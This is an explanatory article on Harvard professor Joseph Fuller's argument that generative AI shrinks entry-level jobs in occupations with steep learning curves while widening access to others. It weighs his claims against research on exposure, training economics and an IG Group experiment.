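# Joseph Fuller on generative AI and the erosion of entry-level career ladders

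## Who is Joseph Fuller, and what does the argument say?

Joseph Fuller is a professor of management practice at Harvard Business School who studies how companies organise work and whom they hire. Since 2025 he has argued that generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, threatens the way many occupations train their own experts. Junior employees learn their trade by doing work the firm needs, such as credit checks or routine monthly reports. When AI can do the same tasks more cheaply, the firm has little reason to hire juniors, and the training disappears along with the jobs. Some years later the firm needs experienced people and finds too few. Fuller said "you can't have a five-year-old unless you had a one-year-old", referring to years of service, in *AI and the Future of Work*, a MINDWORKS podcast interview.

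Fuller also argues that AI could open some jobs to more people, a point that press coverage tends to leave out. These jobs are hard to enter because they demand technical knowledge that few people have. If AI supplies that knowledge, employers can consider candidates they would once have turned away. Fuller expects this to happen in some occupations while entry-level opportunities shrink in others.

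Others share the worry about training. Patrick Harker, who teaches at Wharton and ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, states a version of it in the title of *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026).

### The terms of the argument

An entry-level job here means one open to people with little or no experience, in which the worker both produces and learns. Fuller's usual example is the first-year credit analyst, who decides whether a customer may buy now and pay later. The analyst applies the company's rules, which cover the size of the account, the price the customer is paying, and whether the customer has dealt with the company before. Generative AI is good at applying rules to long records of past cases, so it costs less than a beginner for this work.

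The learning curve describes how a worker's skill and value rise with time in an occupation. A supermarket cashier learns most of the job within weeks. Fuller told MINDWORKS that a credit analyst needs three to five years to handle complicated transactions and to see when the rules themselves ought to change. He judges the steepness of the curve from pay. If people with several years in a role earn much more than newcomers, he told the workplace publication Charter, then the years must have taught them something valuable, "assuming the pricing mechanism for talent is rational". That assumption may not always hold, because employers also pay for seniority out of custom or to stop people leaving.

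Part of what workers pick up on the way is tacit knowledge, know-how that is gained by doing and watching and is hard to write down. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready but would struggle to explain how. In Fuller's office example, an AI system would sensibly refuse credit to a company whose accounts break the credit rules. But an experienced employee may know that the company is developing a part for next year's product, that the two firms have dealt with each other for fifty years, and that a rival is courting its engineers. Tacit knowledge matters to the argument because if seniors could write down everything they know, a manual could replace the junior years and the loss of entry-level jobs would do firms much less harm.

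Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do or speed up. Fuller made this estimate with the consulting company Accenture's research arm, Accenture Research, for the roughly 900 occupations that the US Department of Labor tracks. He described the results in OpenAI's *The Future of Work Series* (2025), a recorded conversation with OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Average exposure was about 41 percent of working hours, but Fuller thought the average was uninteresting because occupations vary so widely. Roofers have the lowest exposure, at about 9 percent, while credit and financial analysts are in the 70s and 80s.

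A high score means that AI could do the work, but often nobody has handed the work over to it. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of American workers which tasks they use generative AI for. They found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in use but far from all of it. Within most occupations, fewer than half of workers had started using it. One of the four researchers, the Harvard economist David Deming, co-founded one of Fuller's two research projects with him.

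The last term is the staffing pyramid, a firm structure in which many juniors support a few seniors. In a large law firm, a partner brings in the client and signs off the advice, while several associates do the searching and drafting. Software companies have a wide base too. At the kind Fuller modelled, about 60 percent of the staff are "individual contributors", such as ordinary software engineers, and he estimates that AI coding tools make them almost 60 percent more productive. Fuller expects many firms to respond by having fewer engineers for each supervisor, though they could instead build more software with the same people.

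### From Monitor to Harvard

Fuller spent about 25 years in a business with this structure. As an undergraduate he became research assistant to Michael Porter, the Harvard professor whose work shaped the modern study of business strategy. After business school he, Porter and others started a consulting firm, Monitor (now Monitor Deloitte). He was its first employee and for a long time its chief executive. Consulting firms hire a class of new analysts each year, and Chatterji asked him whether that class would be larger, smaller or different if he ran such a firm today. Fuller said that nobody should expect new analysts to be as skilled with AI as earlier classes were with older tools. He then moved on to what consultants will sell (software agents in place of slide presentations) and never said how many analysts he would hire, although his argument depends on that number.

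Fuller joined the Harvard faculty around 2012 or 2013 and came to study labour by accident. After the recession of 2008 and 2009, the business school had begun a study of American competitiveness and surveyed its alumni. Fuller told Roy (2022) that the alumni saw the American workforce as an old source of advantage that had waned dramatically. He asked who was studying this, learned that no one was, and took it on much as he would have a consulting assignment in an unfamiliar industry. The work outgrew the original study, and the school made it a separate project, Managing the Future of Work, which Fuller runs with the economist William Kerr. Some years later, after chairing a Harvard task force on workforce issues, Fuller set up the Project on Workforce with Deming. It focuses more narrowly on upward mobility, skills gaps and income polarisation. ASU+GSV Summit's *Joseph Fuller*, a speaker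 biography, describes it as a joint effort of Harvard's schools of business, government and education.

Managing the Future of Work starts from questions that people in companies, unions and government need answered, and Fuller told MINDWORKS that it produces little that a peer-reviewed journal would count as scholarship. He says he reads the academic work and benefits from most of it, but he complains that a head of personnel who finishes an article still doesn't know what to do differently. Speaking to Chatterji, he called such work "neutron research", after the bomb that kills people but leaves buildings standing.

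Fuller talks to executives constantly and knows how they make hiring decisions, which an economist working from payroll records may not. But writing for executives doesn't go through peer review, where referees press authors to show their method and rule out other explanations. His percentages are best read as the output of models whose assumptions someone else might have set differently. His prediction of a shortage of experts comes from long experience of the firms in question, but it is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

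Fuller's outside positions also matter. He joined the board of Western Governors University, which he describes as the largest online university in the United States, in 2017. He became its chair in March 2024, according to WGU's *Joseph B. Fuller Appointed Chair of Western Governors University Board of Trustees* (2024), and WGU's *Driven by Students, Guided by Education Innovators* still lists him in the post. The hopeful half of his argument predicts roughly that employers will care less about selective colleges and more about demonstrated skills, which would benefit an online university. Accenture, his research partner on exposure, earns fees from helping companies adopt new technology. Fuller also sits on the board of Aera Technology, which sells AI software for business decisions. He disclosed this when he praised the company on MINDWORKS. He recommended it in the OpenAI conversation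 without mentioning a board seat, though he may not have held one yet. These ties don't make his argument wrong. They bear more on his advice to adopt AI fast than on his warning about juniors, which does little to promote the technology.

### How the view changed

In a January 2022 interview with Roy, before ChatGPT existed, Fuller discussed AI mainly as a tool for screening job applicants. He had recently estimated that screening software affected more than 25 million Americans by rejecting applicants for things like a six-month gap in a résumé. He already favoured learning on the job and was urging states to expand work-based learning for high-school students. He had also written about talent pipelines, and the interview page lists "Manage Your Talent Pipeline Like a Supply Chain" among his recent publications. Both ideas later became part of his argument about generative AI.

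By June 2023, Fuller expected a handful of white-collar jobs to "dwindle hugely", according to *Harvard's future of work professor sees one job in particular disappearing* (Thier, 2023). He would not have wanted to be someone who writes 20-page summaries of business books. He thought routine contract lawyers would be among the first to suffer, losing 90 percent of their billable hours. People would still be needed for judgment, motivation and collaboration, which he called "the fun part of work". In 2023 he talked about losing dull tasks more or less as pure gain, and how people acquire judgment did not come up.

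In 2025, Fuller and researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, worked out a new argument for an article in *Harvard Business Review*. According to the institute's notice about the article, AI could affect nearly 50 million American jobs, shrinking entry-level roles in fields with a steep learning curve while opening some specialised jobs to more people. In this argument, dull tasks also serve as practice for beginners. Fuller told Charter at about the same time that a beginner whose tasks go to AI is like "a hitter having fewer at-bats", and that it becomes harder "to get on the bottom of the escalator".

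Fuller uses the contract lawyer again in the Charter interview, this time as an example of a job that opens to more people. If an AI system can supply the contract law of the jurisdiction and the details of every contract the company has signed, the employer has less reason to pick the candidate with the top grade in the contracts course, and may prefer one who writes well or is good with people. Both accounts can be true, since a legal department might hire fewer contract lawyers and choose them on different grounds. But a wider field of candidates does not mean more jobs. Fuller was talking in 2023 about how much work would be left, and in 2025 about who could compete for it.

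In *The Expertise Upheaval*, published in July 2025, Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues set out the full argument and sorted occupations by whether AI would make them harder or easier to enter. In their summary, they now emphasize that generative AI is "changing how people get good at work". Matt Sigelman founded the Burning Glass Institute, and another co-author, Michael Fenlon, used to be head of human resources at the accounting and consulting firm PwC. That summer Fuller described the findings to the economist Chatterji, who welcomed the part about occupations becoming easier to enter but doubted that the data up to then showed AI making entry-level jobs scarcer.

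Fuller's advice to young people follows from the same argument. In CBS News' *Experts offer advice to new college grads on entering the workforce*, he said that almost any graduate will have to use AI fairly well from the first day, as an earlier generation had to know Microsoft Office, and that the way to learn is to argue with it and ask it to take different perspectives. He also advised graduates to work on their biggest social weakness. Someone who avoids speaking in groups, for example, should practise it, because employers will penalise people who can't do it more severely than they used to. Finally, he suggested looking for companies that are adapting to the technology, since they offer the best chances to learn. This is reasonable advice for a graduate competing with others, but it does not change the number of jobs available, which employers decide.

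His later interviews focus more on what companies should do. In October 2025 he discussed the rewards of early AI adoption on a podcast for personnel managers, which Harvard Business School's *Guest Episode* (2025) rebroadcast. In HBS Online's *Joe Fuller on AI and Rethinking Work*, he told managers to redesign work around AI instead of adding it to existing processes, as most do. The notice for *Unpacking the Talent Shift That AI Could Spark* (Silverthorne, 2026), a February interview, begins with the hopeful half of his argument, that AI may open more roles to people who are good with it but lack credentials or experience.

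By September 2026, with American unemployment at around 4.1 percent, interviewers were instead asking Fuller why so little seemed to have happened. In *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet*, Boles (2026) reports his answer that companies' clumsy implementation is much of the obstacle to large-scale disruption. A year earlier he had told Chatterji that the technology was advancing faster than forecasters had predicted, but that companies were adopting it more slowly than he would have guessed. If he is right, a calm labour market is weak evidence against his forecast, because a firm that has not yet handed its routine work to AI still needs juniors to do it. His explanation also leaves open when the disruption would happen.

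## How would AI close some careers to beginners and open others?

Once a company hands routine work to AI, the effect on beginners depends on how people learn the occupation. Fuller expects fewer openings in occupations where beginners start with simple tasks and learn on the job, and easier entry into those where they must first master technical knowledge to get hired.

### The credit analyst and the contract lawyer

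Fuller discusses the credit analyst most fully in MINDWORKS's *AI's Expertise Upheaval*. A first-year analyst grants or refuses credit by rules that also cover the buyer's location and whether the sale would win market share or only sustain an existing account. Because the rules are explicit and the records of past cases are long, Fuller thinks AI will soon have "essentially no likelihood of hallucinating", or making things up. That claim is stronger than he needs, because the company will prefer the software if it costs less than the beginner and its mistakes are no more expensive.

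So the company stops hiring first-years. For a while nothing goes wrong, because its existing analysts still handle the difficult cases and notice when the AI has made something up. But those analysts took three to five years to get that good, and they started by applying the rules, so if the company hires no first-years in 2026, it won't have any fourth-year analysts of its own in 2029.

AI can close a career to beginners even if it never matches them at everything. Fuller points out that an analyst with some experience can use AI to get through more work, and the company may then not need another newcomer. He also expects that as the software improves, people will need more experience to be worth more than it, so a second-year analyst could later face the competition that first-years face now. But cheaper credit checks might lead the company to consider many small buyers it used to ignore,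 and some of those cases would need a person. Fuller's example leaves this out because it assumes a fixed amount of work.

Contract law is the opposite case, because an AI system can supply the technical knowledge. Fuller told Charter that such a system could compare a proposed consulting contract with every other one the company has on file, and that no candidate will ever match that knowledge. The legal department might then hire an English major with a better writing sample, or someone who speaks a second language, over the candidate with the top grade in contract law.

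This is a modest opening, because AI changes which lawyer gets the post but every candidate still needs the degree and licence. Fuller's other example, from MINDWORKS, goes further. AI can build the basic frame of a website, but its text and pictures tend to be unoriginal because it imitates competitors' sites. An employer could therefore hire someone who understands the company's strategy and has ideas, even if that person never learned to build websites. Fuller concedes that hiring is "always a relative phenomena", in which employers compare candidates' qualifications and may keep favouring the usual credentials. He still expects them to look more widely, because the labour force is growing slowly and social skills matter more than they used to.

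Labour economists explain how one technology could have both effects by looking at which tasks it automates. In an example from MIT lecture slides (2026), an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks to automation. If those are the expert tasks, the remaining work demands less expertise, employment rises, and wages stay flat or fall. Automating the inexpert tasks instead leaves work that demands more expertise, and wages rise while employment stays flat or falls. The contract lawyer loses expert tasks, while credit analysis as an occupation loses inexpert ones. An economist at the Dallas Fed adds that the same task can be expert work for one person and inexpert work for a colleague. Applying book learning is a new graduate's most skilled task but a veteran's least skilled, so AI can replace the graduate and help the veteran.

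### How the 2025 report sorts occupations

Sigelman (2024) had already divided jobs this way in *Preparing for the Human Economy*. He used marketing specialists as his example of a career losing its entry-level jobs, and database architects as his example of a job becoming more accessible. In *The Expertise Upheaval*, Sigelman, Fuller, Fenlon, Erik Leiden and Gwynn Guilford extended the idea to the whole American labour market, which required them to measure learning curves.

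They used Fuller's measure, the pay gap between experienced and new workers. Where pay hardly rises with experience, they infer that people learn most of what matters at the start. In the aiEDU Studios podcast episode *Matt Sigelman*, Sigelman gives the example of a bus driver, whose job is to show up on time and not crash the bus, whether after three weeks or thirty years. Professionals, by contrast, typically begin with "humble tasks", move on to harder ones and eventually develop intuition.

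The authors then combined the pay gap with exposure scores. According to Boston in *Using AI to Review a Paper*, they narrowed tens of thousands of occupations to 273 on which they expected AI to have a significant effect, then divided these into growth roles and mastery roles. The table gives Boston's figures for the number of workers. The examples come from Bruno Manno, a policy adviser who described the research in Washington Monthly.

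| | Growth roles | Mastery roles |
|---|---|---|
| How people learn | Gradually, through experience | Mostly at the start, from codified knowledge |
| Expected effect of AI | Entry narrows | Entry widens |
| US workers | 17.8 million (about 12%) | 28.6 million (about 19%) |
| Examples | Marketing associate, junior project manager, paralegal | Network administrator, data analyst, computer-aided design technician |

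Growth roles also pay 28 percent more on average, according to another ChatGPT summary, which Boston judged "concise and accurate" after reading the whole report. So most of the opportunities AI would create are in lower-paid work than those it would take away. A graduate who can't get work as a junior project manager and becomes a network administrator instead may start on a decent salary, but it will probably grow less.

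The authors expect outcomes to vary within each group. Among growth roles, they use "flattened pyramids" for occupations that employ many juniors and where AI removes much of the need for them, and "severed pathways" for occupations that had few junior posts to begin with and lose most of them to AI. Among mastery roles, AI helps newcomers most where the barriers to entry were high and it can lower them a lot. It does little for aspiring construction managers, because it barely lowers the high barriers they face, or for aspiring customer service representatives, because that job was never hard to enter.

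On MINDWORKS, Fuller swaps the report's two labels. He calls the credit analyst's job a mastery job, because the analyst gains mastery by working along the experience curve, and he calls the jobs that open up "growth positions". He also says that the jobs that open up make up 17 percent of the total and outnumber those that close by about 40 percent. By the report's count of workers, the difference is about 60 percent. The argument is the same under either set of names, but a listener who looks up an occupation in the report could draw the wrong conclusion. Manno defines the groups correctly but then describes mastery roles as jobs that "don't easily accommodate newcomers", which is the opposite of the report's prediction.

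The exposure figures that Fuller produced with Accenture, which are in the 70s and 80s for credit analysts, come from a separate model. Fuller told OpenAI that he and his partners also modelled six major industries with their current staffing, then applied the estimates to see how the ratio of junior to senior staff would change. The changes differed by industry.

The 75 percent estimate for credit analysts combines the hours AI would take over with the hours in which it would help a person work faster, so it isn't enough to predict what happens to beginners. If AI takes over 75 of every 100 hours, the other 25 probably contain the difficult cases, which the company will give to experienced people. If it mostly speeds people up, a beginner can still do the job and learn from it. Sigelman told Nafez, in *The Shifting Career Ladder*, that the jobs with the most automation also have the most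 augmentation, meaning help that lets workers do more. He puts the correlation at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### What pay and exposure can measure

Pay is a reasonable proxy for learning, and the Dallas Fed economist also used it to tell tacit from codified knowledge, but it can overstate or understate how much people learn. It can overstate learning because employers pay for seniority out of custom. Employers also promote good performers and lose weak ones, so an occupation's experienced workers are a selected group, some of whom would have earned more from the start if employers had been able to recognise their ability. Pay can understate learning where a union contract or a public pay scale fixes wages. Either error could put an occupation in the wrong group.

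A more serious difficulty is that pay differences don't identify which part of the job people learn from. Suppose a fifth-year credit analyst earns twice as much as a first-year because five years of experience have made her better at the job. She may have learned by applying the rules hundreds of times, by sitting in on negotiations, or by seeing what became of the customers she approved. Fuller's prediction depends on her having learned from the routine work. If she learned mostly from the rest of the job, a company could give the routine work to AI and still train beginners, provided it was willing to pay them while they learned.

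Olga Pirog, who led data and AI transformation at the trading company IG Group, used to think writers could learn only by writing hundreds of drafts, according to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026). She changed her mind after watching colleagues use AI, and would now teach people what makes writing good. But she also says nobody develops judgment without doing the work. This is one manager's experience in one kind of job, and it suggests that beginners need some practice but perhaps less repetition than firms used to give them.

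The exposure scores also have weaknesses. Sigelman and colleagues drew on a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, who judged how far language models could help with the tasks in each occupation. Boston notes that the raters knew language models well but did not work in the occupations they rated, a weakness Eloundou and her co-authors acknowledged. A rater who has never worked in credit may not know that half of a "routine" check is telephoning someone for a missing figure. The scores also leave out adoption, and Sigelman and colleagues admit that uncertainty about AI's capabilities and "the speed of adoption" makes the size and timing of the effect hard to forecast.

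Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, measured entry more directly. They had language models rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations requires, with and without an AI assistant. They also estimated which tasks AI would take over completely. They then calculated how far each occupation's expertise requirement would fall and how many more workers would meet it. Occupations with almost the same exposure to AI differed widely in how many more workers would qualify. This supports Fuller's decision to look beyond exposure, although it does not test his use of pay.

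In Hosseini and Lichtinger's simulations, the pool of qualified people grows most in occupations that demand fairly high expertise. It grows much less in the most demanding ones, because few workers are close enough to qualifying to benefit when AI lowers the requirements. A larger pool also pushes pay down, so newcomers may enter a well-paid occupation just as its pay falls. When the model includes the cost of retraining, lower barriers reduce wage inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, with roughly 80 percent of that reduction occurring within nine years. But when they add the productivity gains from AI, which are greatest in high-expertise jobs, inequality rises overall. The simulations rely on AI systems' own ratings of how much AI helps, which Hosseini and Lichtinger say are hard to validate, and do not model how fast companies adopt the technology.

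### How far AI can carry an outsider

AI can open jobs to beginners only if a person using it can do work that used to require training. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The GenAI Wall Effect* with 78 employees at IG Group in Britain. Twelve were web analysts, who write the investing articles on the company's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who knew the field but did not write such articles, and 40 were technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists.

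Everyone first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, then wrote it. The researchers gave some randomly chosen participants an AI tool built for the company. Graders scored the results from 1 to 5. The table combines average scores from Harvard Business Review and from Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*.

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
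|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 or 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and both groups of outsiders beat web analysts who worked without it. In the writing task, AI brought the marketing specialists level with the web analysts but left the technology specialists well behind. The technology specialists' score with AI was 3.42 according to Rand, but Harvard Business Review reports 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it. Either way, AI improved the quality of their writing little or not at all. But across the groups, it cut planning time from about 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

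The technology specialists made mistakes when they edited the AI's drafts. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the specialists shortened articles that needed length to rank well in search engines and cut the lines that invite a reader to act. One data scientist instead "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Bojinov told Charter that people who don't understand an area are "just performing at the baseline of the model". They may catch a blatant mistake, but they can't improve on the draft.

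This result partly supports Fuller's argument. AI closed the gap completely in planning, which follows a template and depends on knowledge that people can write down. Mastery roles, by definition, demand a lot of such knowledge. The experiment also suggests that someone from a neighbouring field can do a specialist's work with AI's help. Fuller's contract lawyer, who has studied law but did not get the top grade, is in a similar position to the marketing specialists. A history graduate who hopes to run a computer network with AI is closer to the technologists, and would have trouble recognising a bad answer.

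However, only twelve web analysts took part in the experiment, some with AI and some without, so a few unusual articles could move their average. All the participants already had jobs at the company, so the researchers tested sideways moves by working adults rather than entry by beginners. The participants also worked on only one kind of marketing article. Charter points out that software engineers, product managers and marketers building a new product feature might show a different pattern.

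The researchers designed the experiment in 2024, and AI has improved a lot since. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to shift. With a good enough tool, a technologist could match the web analysts by leaving the AI's draft unchanged, but then the company would have little reason to employ anyone to write the article. A job opens up in the way Fuller describes only if AI can replace years of training but the work still requires a person. That state may last much longer in some occupations than in others. Fuller told MINDWORKS that it is "arguably close to impossible" to work out when AI's improvement will slow down.

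Data analysts may be an early case. The 2025 scheme classes data analyst as a mastery role, which more people should be able to enter. But later research on technology careers by the Burning Glass Institute (2026) put data analyst and helpdesk associate among the entry-level roles most exposed to automation. Both could be right, since AI can make a job easier to learn while employers need fewer people to do it. The institute did the research with NPower, which trains people for technology jobs. NPower (2026) reports in its summary that employers want early-career staff who already have two to three years of experience, so a candidate whom AI has helped with the technical skills would still be turned down for lack of experience.

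## What do firms stand to lose, and what does Fuller tell them to do?

A firm that hires fewer juniors saves money immediately, but it may take years to notice that it has missed a future leader. Fuller gave Charter the example of a professional services firm he had just worked with, where about one in 200 hires rises towards partnership exceptionally fast. AI can probably automate or speed up 40 to 45 percent of entry-level analysts' hours, so a firm that used to hire 200 of them might now hire 110. Fuller asked how the firm could know that the one exceptional hire would be among the 110.

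He left that as a question, so the following calculation is not his. If each hire has an independent 1 in 200 chance of being a fast mover, an intake of 200 contains one on average and an intake of 110 contains 0.55. Cutting the intake from 200 to 110 raises the chance of a year with no fast mover from about 37 percent (0.995²⁰⁰) to about 58 percent (0.995¹¹⁰). The chance of three such years in a row rises from about 5 percent to about 19 percent.

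Firms don't hire at random, but Fuller thinks recruiters can't tell who will do well. If they could, they would drop the 90 weakest candidates and lose very little. When the firm looked back at its fast movers, it found that many had been unusual hires. He describes someone who finished a classics PhD, applied, and happened to get an interview with an office head who had also studied classics. An AI system applying the firm's hiring rules to a pile of résumés would have picked "yet another kid from Wharton". If that is right, the firm's chances are worse than 42 percent, because it drops the unusual candidates first.

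The evidence for this is thin, because fast movers are so rare that the firm can have looked at only a few, and Fuller doesn't mention how many equally unusual hires did badly. He still advises employers to search more widely, for people with curiosity, a proven capacity to learn, and social skills such as negotiating and dealing with strangers. He told MINDWORKS that this would favour women, who make up 58 percent of American college students and, by his figures, outperform men on social skills by 25 to 33 percent. With 110 places, the firm would have to become about 1.8 times as good at finding fast movers to get back to its old odds.

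### Who pays for training?

Even a firm that expects to need experts may decide not to train them. Harker argues that firms always hired juniors mainly to turn them into seniors. A partner checked the first-year associate's document and often had it redone, and a senior doctor often retook the patient history a resident had taken. The juniors' output covered part of the cost of training them.

Suppose a junior costs $100,000 a year and does work that would otherwise cost the firm $70,000. Training that person costs the firm $30,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the junior's output saves the firm only $5,000, and the cost of training rises to $95,000, even though the junior is as good at the job as before. Harker also cites Matt Beane, who saw a similar loss of practice in operating rooms years before ChatGPT, when surgical robots reduced the time residents spent working on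 cases. Those hospitals still had residents to train, but a company can stop hiring juniors altogether.

A company that pays to train an analyst may lose the analyst to a rival, which can offer a higher salary because it spent nothing on the training. Peter Cappelli, who teaches management at Wharton, told Washington Monthly that employers all want workers with three years' experience but "nobody wants to give them three years' experience".

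In *The Broken Job Ladder*, Zhang (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this becomes a serious problem. Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of routine work, which juniors or a machine can do, and only juniors who have done that work under supervision become seniors. Once the machine is cheaper, the extra cost of employing a junior is the cost of training. If wages can fall freely, juniors cover this cost themselves by accepting low salaries. They are more willing to do so as experts become scarcer and better paid, which limits the shortage.

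But graduates have living costs, lenders don't accept future skills as collateral, and the law restricts unpaid work. When junior pay can't fall far enough, the firm has to cover the difference. It then trains too few people, because rivals hire away some of those it trains and because managers with short horizons put little value on experts who will be ready years later. Firms in the model never stop training entirely, but the shortfall can leave the economy worse off than if AI had never arrived. Even so, the best outcome in Zhang's model is to adopt AI and train fewer people than before, so a fall from 200 hires to 110 could be partly sensible.

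Zhang considers loans for trainees and subsidies for firms. A subsidy works best at the time of training, and only if someone verifies that the job teaches something. Otherwise the government is just paying firms to hire. Zhang's own proposal is a university residency, in which graduates do companies' routine work under a university's supervision. The company pays for the finished work and the graduate pays tuition. This gets around the limit on how low wages can go, but graduates would be paying to do work that used to earn them a salary. The model assumes that AI never becomes able to do the seniors' work.

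Fuller's answer to poaching is to keep experienced staff. With fewer juniors coming up, a company will find it harder to replace a senior software engineer who leaves, and he warns that companies that realise this late will have to pay a lot to hire staff from elsewhere. Retention also makes training worthwhile, because the company that paid for it gets the benefit. But in Zhang's model, experts' salaries rise as experts become scarcer, so keeping them also gets more expensive. And even if every company keeps its experts, the total number of experts doesn't increase.

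Two MIT researchers think juniors can benefit their employers sooner. *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire* (Fore, 2026) reports that Andrew McAfee shares Fuller's worry that companies will lose their apprenticeship ladder if they automate routine work too quickly. McAfee adds that they will also lose their keenest users of AI. In a Deloitte study, about 76 percent of Generation Z had used a standalone AI tool, more than in any other generation. *Our research shows it’s a profound strategic error to cut entry-level jobs* (Nagle, 2025) argues from research on software developers that less experienced people gain most from AI, so a beginner may become valuable faster than before. Nagle advises companies to hire good juniors while competitors are holding back.

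If Nagle is right about speed, training gets cheaper because it takes less time. But a junior can produce more with AI without learning more. In the IG Group experiment, technology specialists planned articles well with AI but couldn't improve the drafts it wrote. Nagle worries that people now ask a chatbot the quick questions they used to ask colleagues, and juniors pick up much of a firm's tacit knowledge by talking to colleagues. He recommends pairing juniors with veterans. This takes up expensive senior time, but he expects AI to free some of it by handling administrative tasks.

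Some large companies say they are already doing what McAfee and Nagle recommend. Fore reports that IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring, that Salesforce announced 1,000 places for graduates and interns, and that Amazon planned to take 11,000 software engineering interns in 2026, about as many as in earlier years. All three sell AI systems, so they have an interest in showing that AI and junior jobs can coexist. An internship also costs much less than several years of training.

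### Learning without the routine work

Fuller's training proposals begin with finding out what people used to learn by experience. A bank might ask its senior credit analysts which cases changed the way they judge customers, then check whether beginners still see such cases once AI handles the ordinary ones. The work is tedious, but without it a company can't know whether a task it has automated was the main part of someone's training.

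The company could then try to recreate those experiences in simulations. A trainee could approve or reject old credit applications and find out the same afternoon which customers defaulted, instead of waiting two years. Fuller told OpenAI that he is a big believer in AI-driven simulations, where the software plays a colleague or client and the trainee can repeat a difficult conversation. He also said simulations are a long way from reproducing physical presence, subtle expressions and tone of voice. So they are weakest at teaching the social skills that he expects employers to value most.

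Fuller offers no trial in which people trained in simulations later did a job as well as people who had learned on the job. Pilots who train in simulators also fly real aircraft, and engineers know far more about how an aircraft will respond than anyone knows about how a nervous client will. Simulations may well replace some practice, but they are not yet a reason for a company to assume it can stop hiring beginners.

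Fuller also suggests recording experts' tacit knowledge so that an AI system can discuss cases with less experienced people. The system could recommend a decision and learn from the expert's reaction, as Fuller says decision software already does. If a credit manager overrules a refusal because the customer has been a supplier for fifty years, the system gains an example that nobody had written down. But the manager may not give the reason, or may be unable to explain it. Managers who realise that the record could make their own jobs unnecessary also have good reason not to help.

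Fuller expects the most useful AI tutors to ask workers questions instead of waiting for theirs. In an example he gave Charter, the software detects that someone is spending too much time on email and too little on an important task, then suggests times to work on it. That could help with time management, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to judge a credit application. Fuller also has in mind a more ambitious tutor that would use information about how a person learns to predict where they will make a mistake, then alert them or their supervisor. He told MINDWORKS that AI coaching was already within single-digit points of human coaching on several measures, but he didn't name the studies.

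All this requires companies to spend more on teaching, after a long period in which American companies cut their formal training budgets. Fuller thinks employees can no longer pick things up as they go, because a new version of an AI system now arrives in about the time it takes to master the last one. He agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that a much larger part of the 40-hour week would have to go to learning, with less output expected at first.

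### Redesigning the work

Fuller tells companies to stop adding AI to their existing processes, which he compares to giving Napoleon's cavalry a lightsaber. He wants them to choose a few important processes and design new versions that get the most out of the technology. This costs more at first because they would have to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. He also wants them to give AI to many more employees, since people are 50 percent more likely to use it outside work than at work. And he wants them to accept what his colleague Amy Edmondson calls "intelligent failures", cheap experiments from which a company learns something even if they don't work. He says too many companies run a few early trials, dislike the results and cut back.

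None of these three priorities for chief executives includes entry-level roles, and the redesign could easily eliminate them. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports on research from Harvard and the business school INSEAD into start-ups built around AI. They were smaller and flatter than other start-ups, had a more senior staff, and did 15 percent less entry-level hiring. A start-up can operate this way because other companies have trained the people it hires. If large companies copy the design, fewer companies will be left to train beginners.

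A company could build learning into the new process, for instance by having juniors review the AI's credit decisions and defend each change to a senior. Whether it does depends on what it wants from AI. Fuller worries that many companies will treat AI as a way to save money and miss its potential for growth. His co-author Sigelman, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, says that employers may give people more valuable tasks or "decide to take the savings".

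Fuller gives consulting firms more drastic advice. If he were running one, he would give the partners a year to stop selling slide presentations and count at least half of the firm's revenue as at risk. Much of consulting is what he calls "information arbitrage", in which consultants combine what they know about a market with data from different parts of the client's organisation. Software that can draw on all of a client's systems will answer many of the client's questions without consultants. But he expects plenty of new work in helping companies reorganise around AI.

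Junior consultants could therefore lose the work they learn on even if their own firm automated nothing, because clients would stop buying it. The new work is also harder to give to a beginner. A 22-year-old can collect sales figures from six departments but will have more trouble persuading the department heads to accept a merger.

### Practical experience before the first job

Fuller doubts that colleges can keep up with AI, and jokes that a 15th-century Oxford don would still understand Harvard College's organisation chart. He wants students to learn more by doing, through apprenticeships, internships and co-op programmes that combine study with work. He calls this a "rent-to-own model" because employers can try out young workers before committing to them. The students gain enough experience to be productive soon after being hired. Fuller leads a course of this kind at Harvard, in which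 more than 900 first-year MBA students travel to fifteen countries to work for local companies.

Fuller would start teaching social skills much earlier. Every fourth-grader should have to stand up and explain something each week, and teachers should put children who never work together on the same team. At business school, AI could teach students an analytical technique before class, leaving class time to discuss what the results mean.

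Employers seem to want beginners who can already do more. According to Fortune (2026), PwC finds that employers in AI-exposed occupations increasingly look for judgment, leadership and collaboration in early-career staff, skills that people have usually developed later. Work placements could help students develop them sooner, but a company with no useful work for a first-year analyst will struggle to find any for a student who stays ten weeks, unless a college or government helps to pay.

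### What if AI replaces the experts too?

Fuller expects a feedback loop to keep raising the break-even point, at which a person has enough experience to be worth hiring. AI lets experienced analysts take on work that would have gone to newcomers, but it also changes their supervisor's job, and so the kind of help the supervisor needs from them. Meanwhile, developers see that companies will pay for software that does the remaining difficult tasks, so they work on those next. Fuller wouldn't guess where this will settle.

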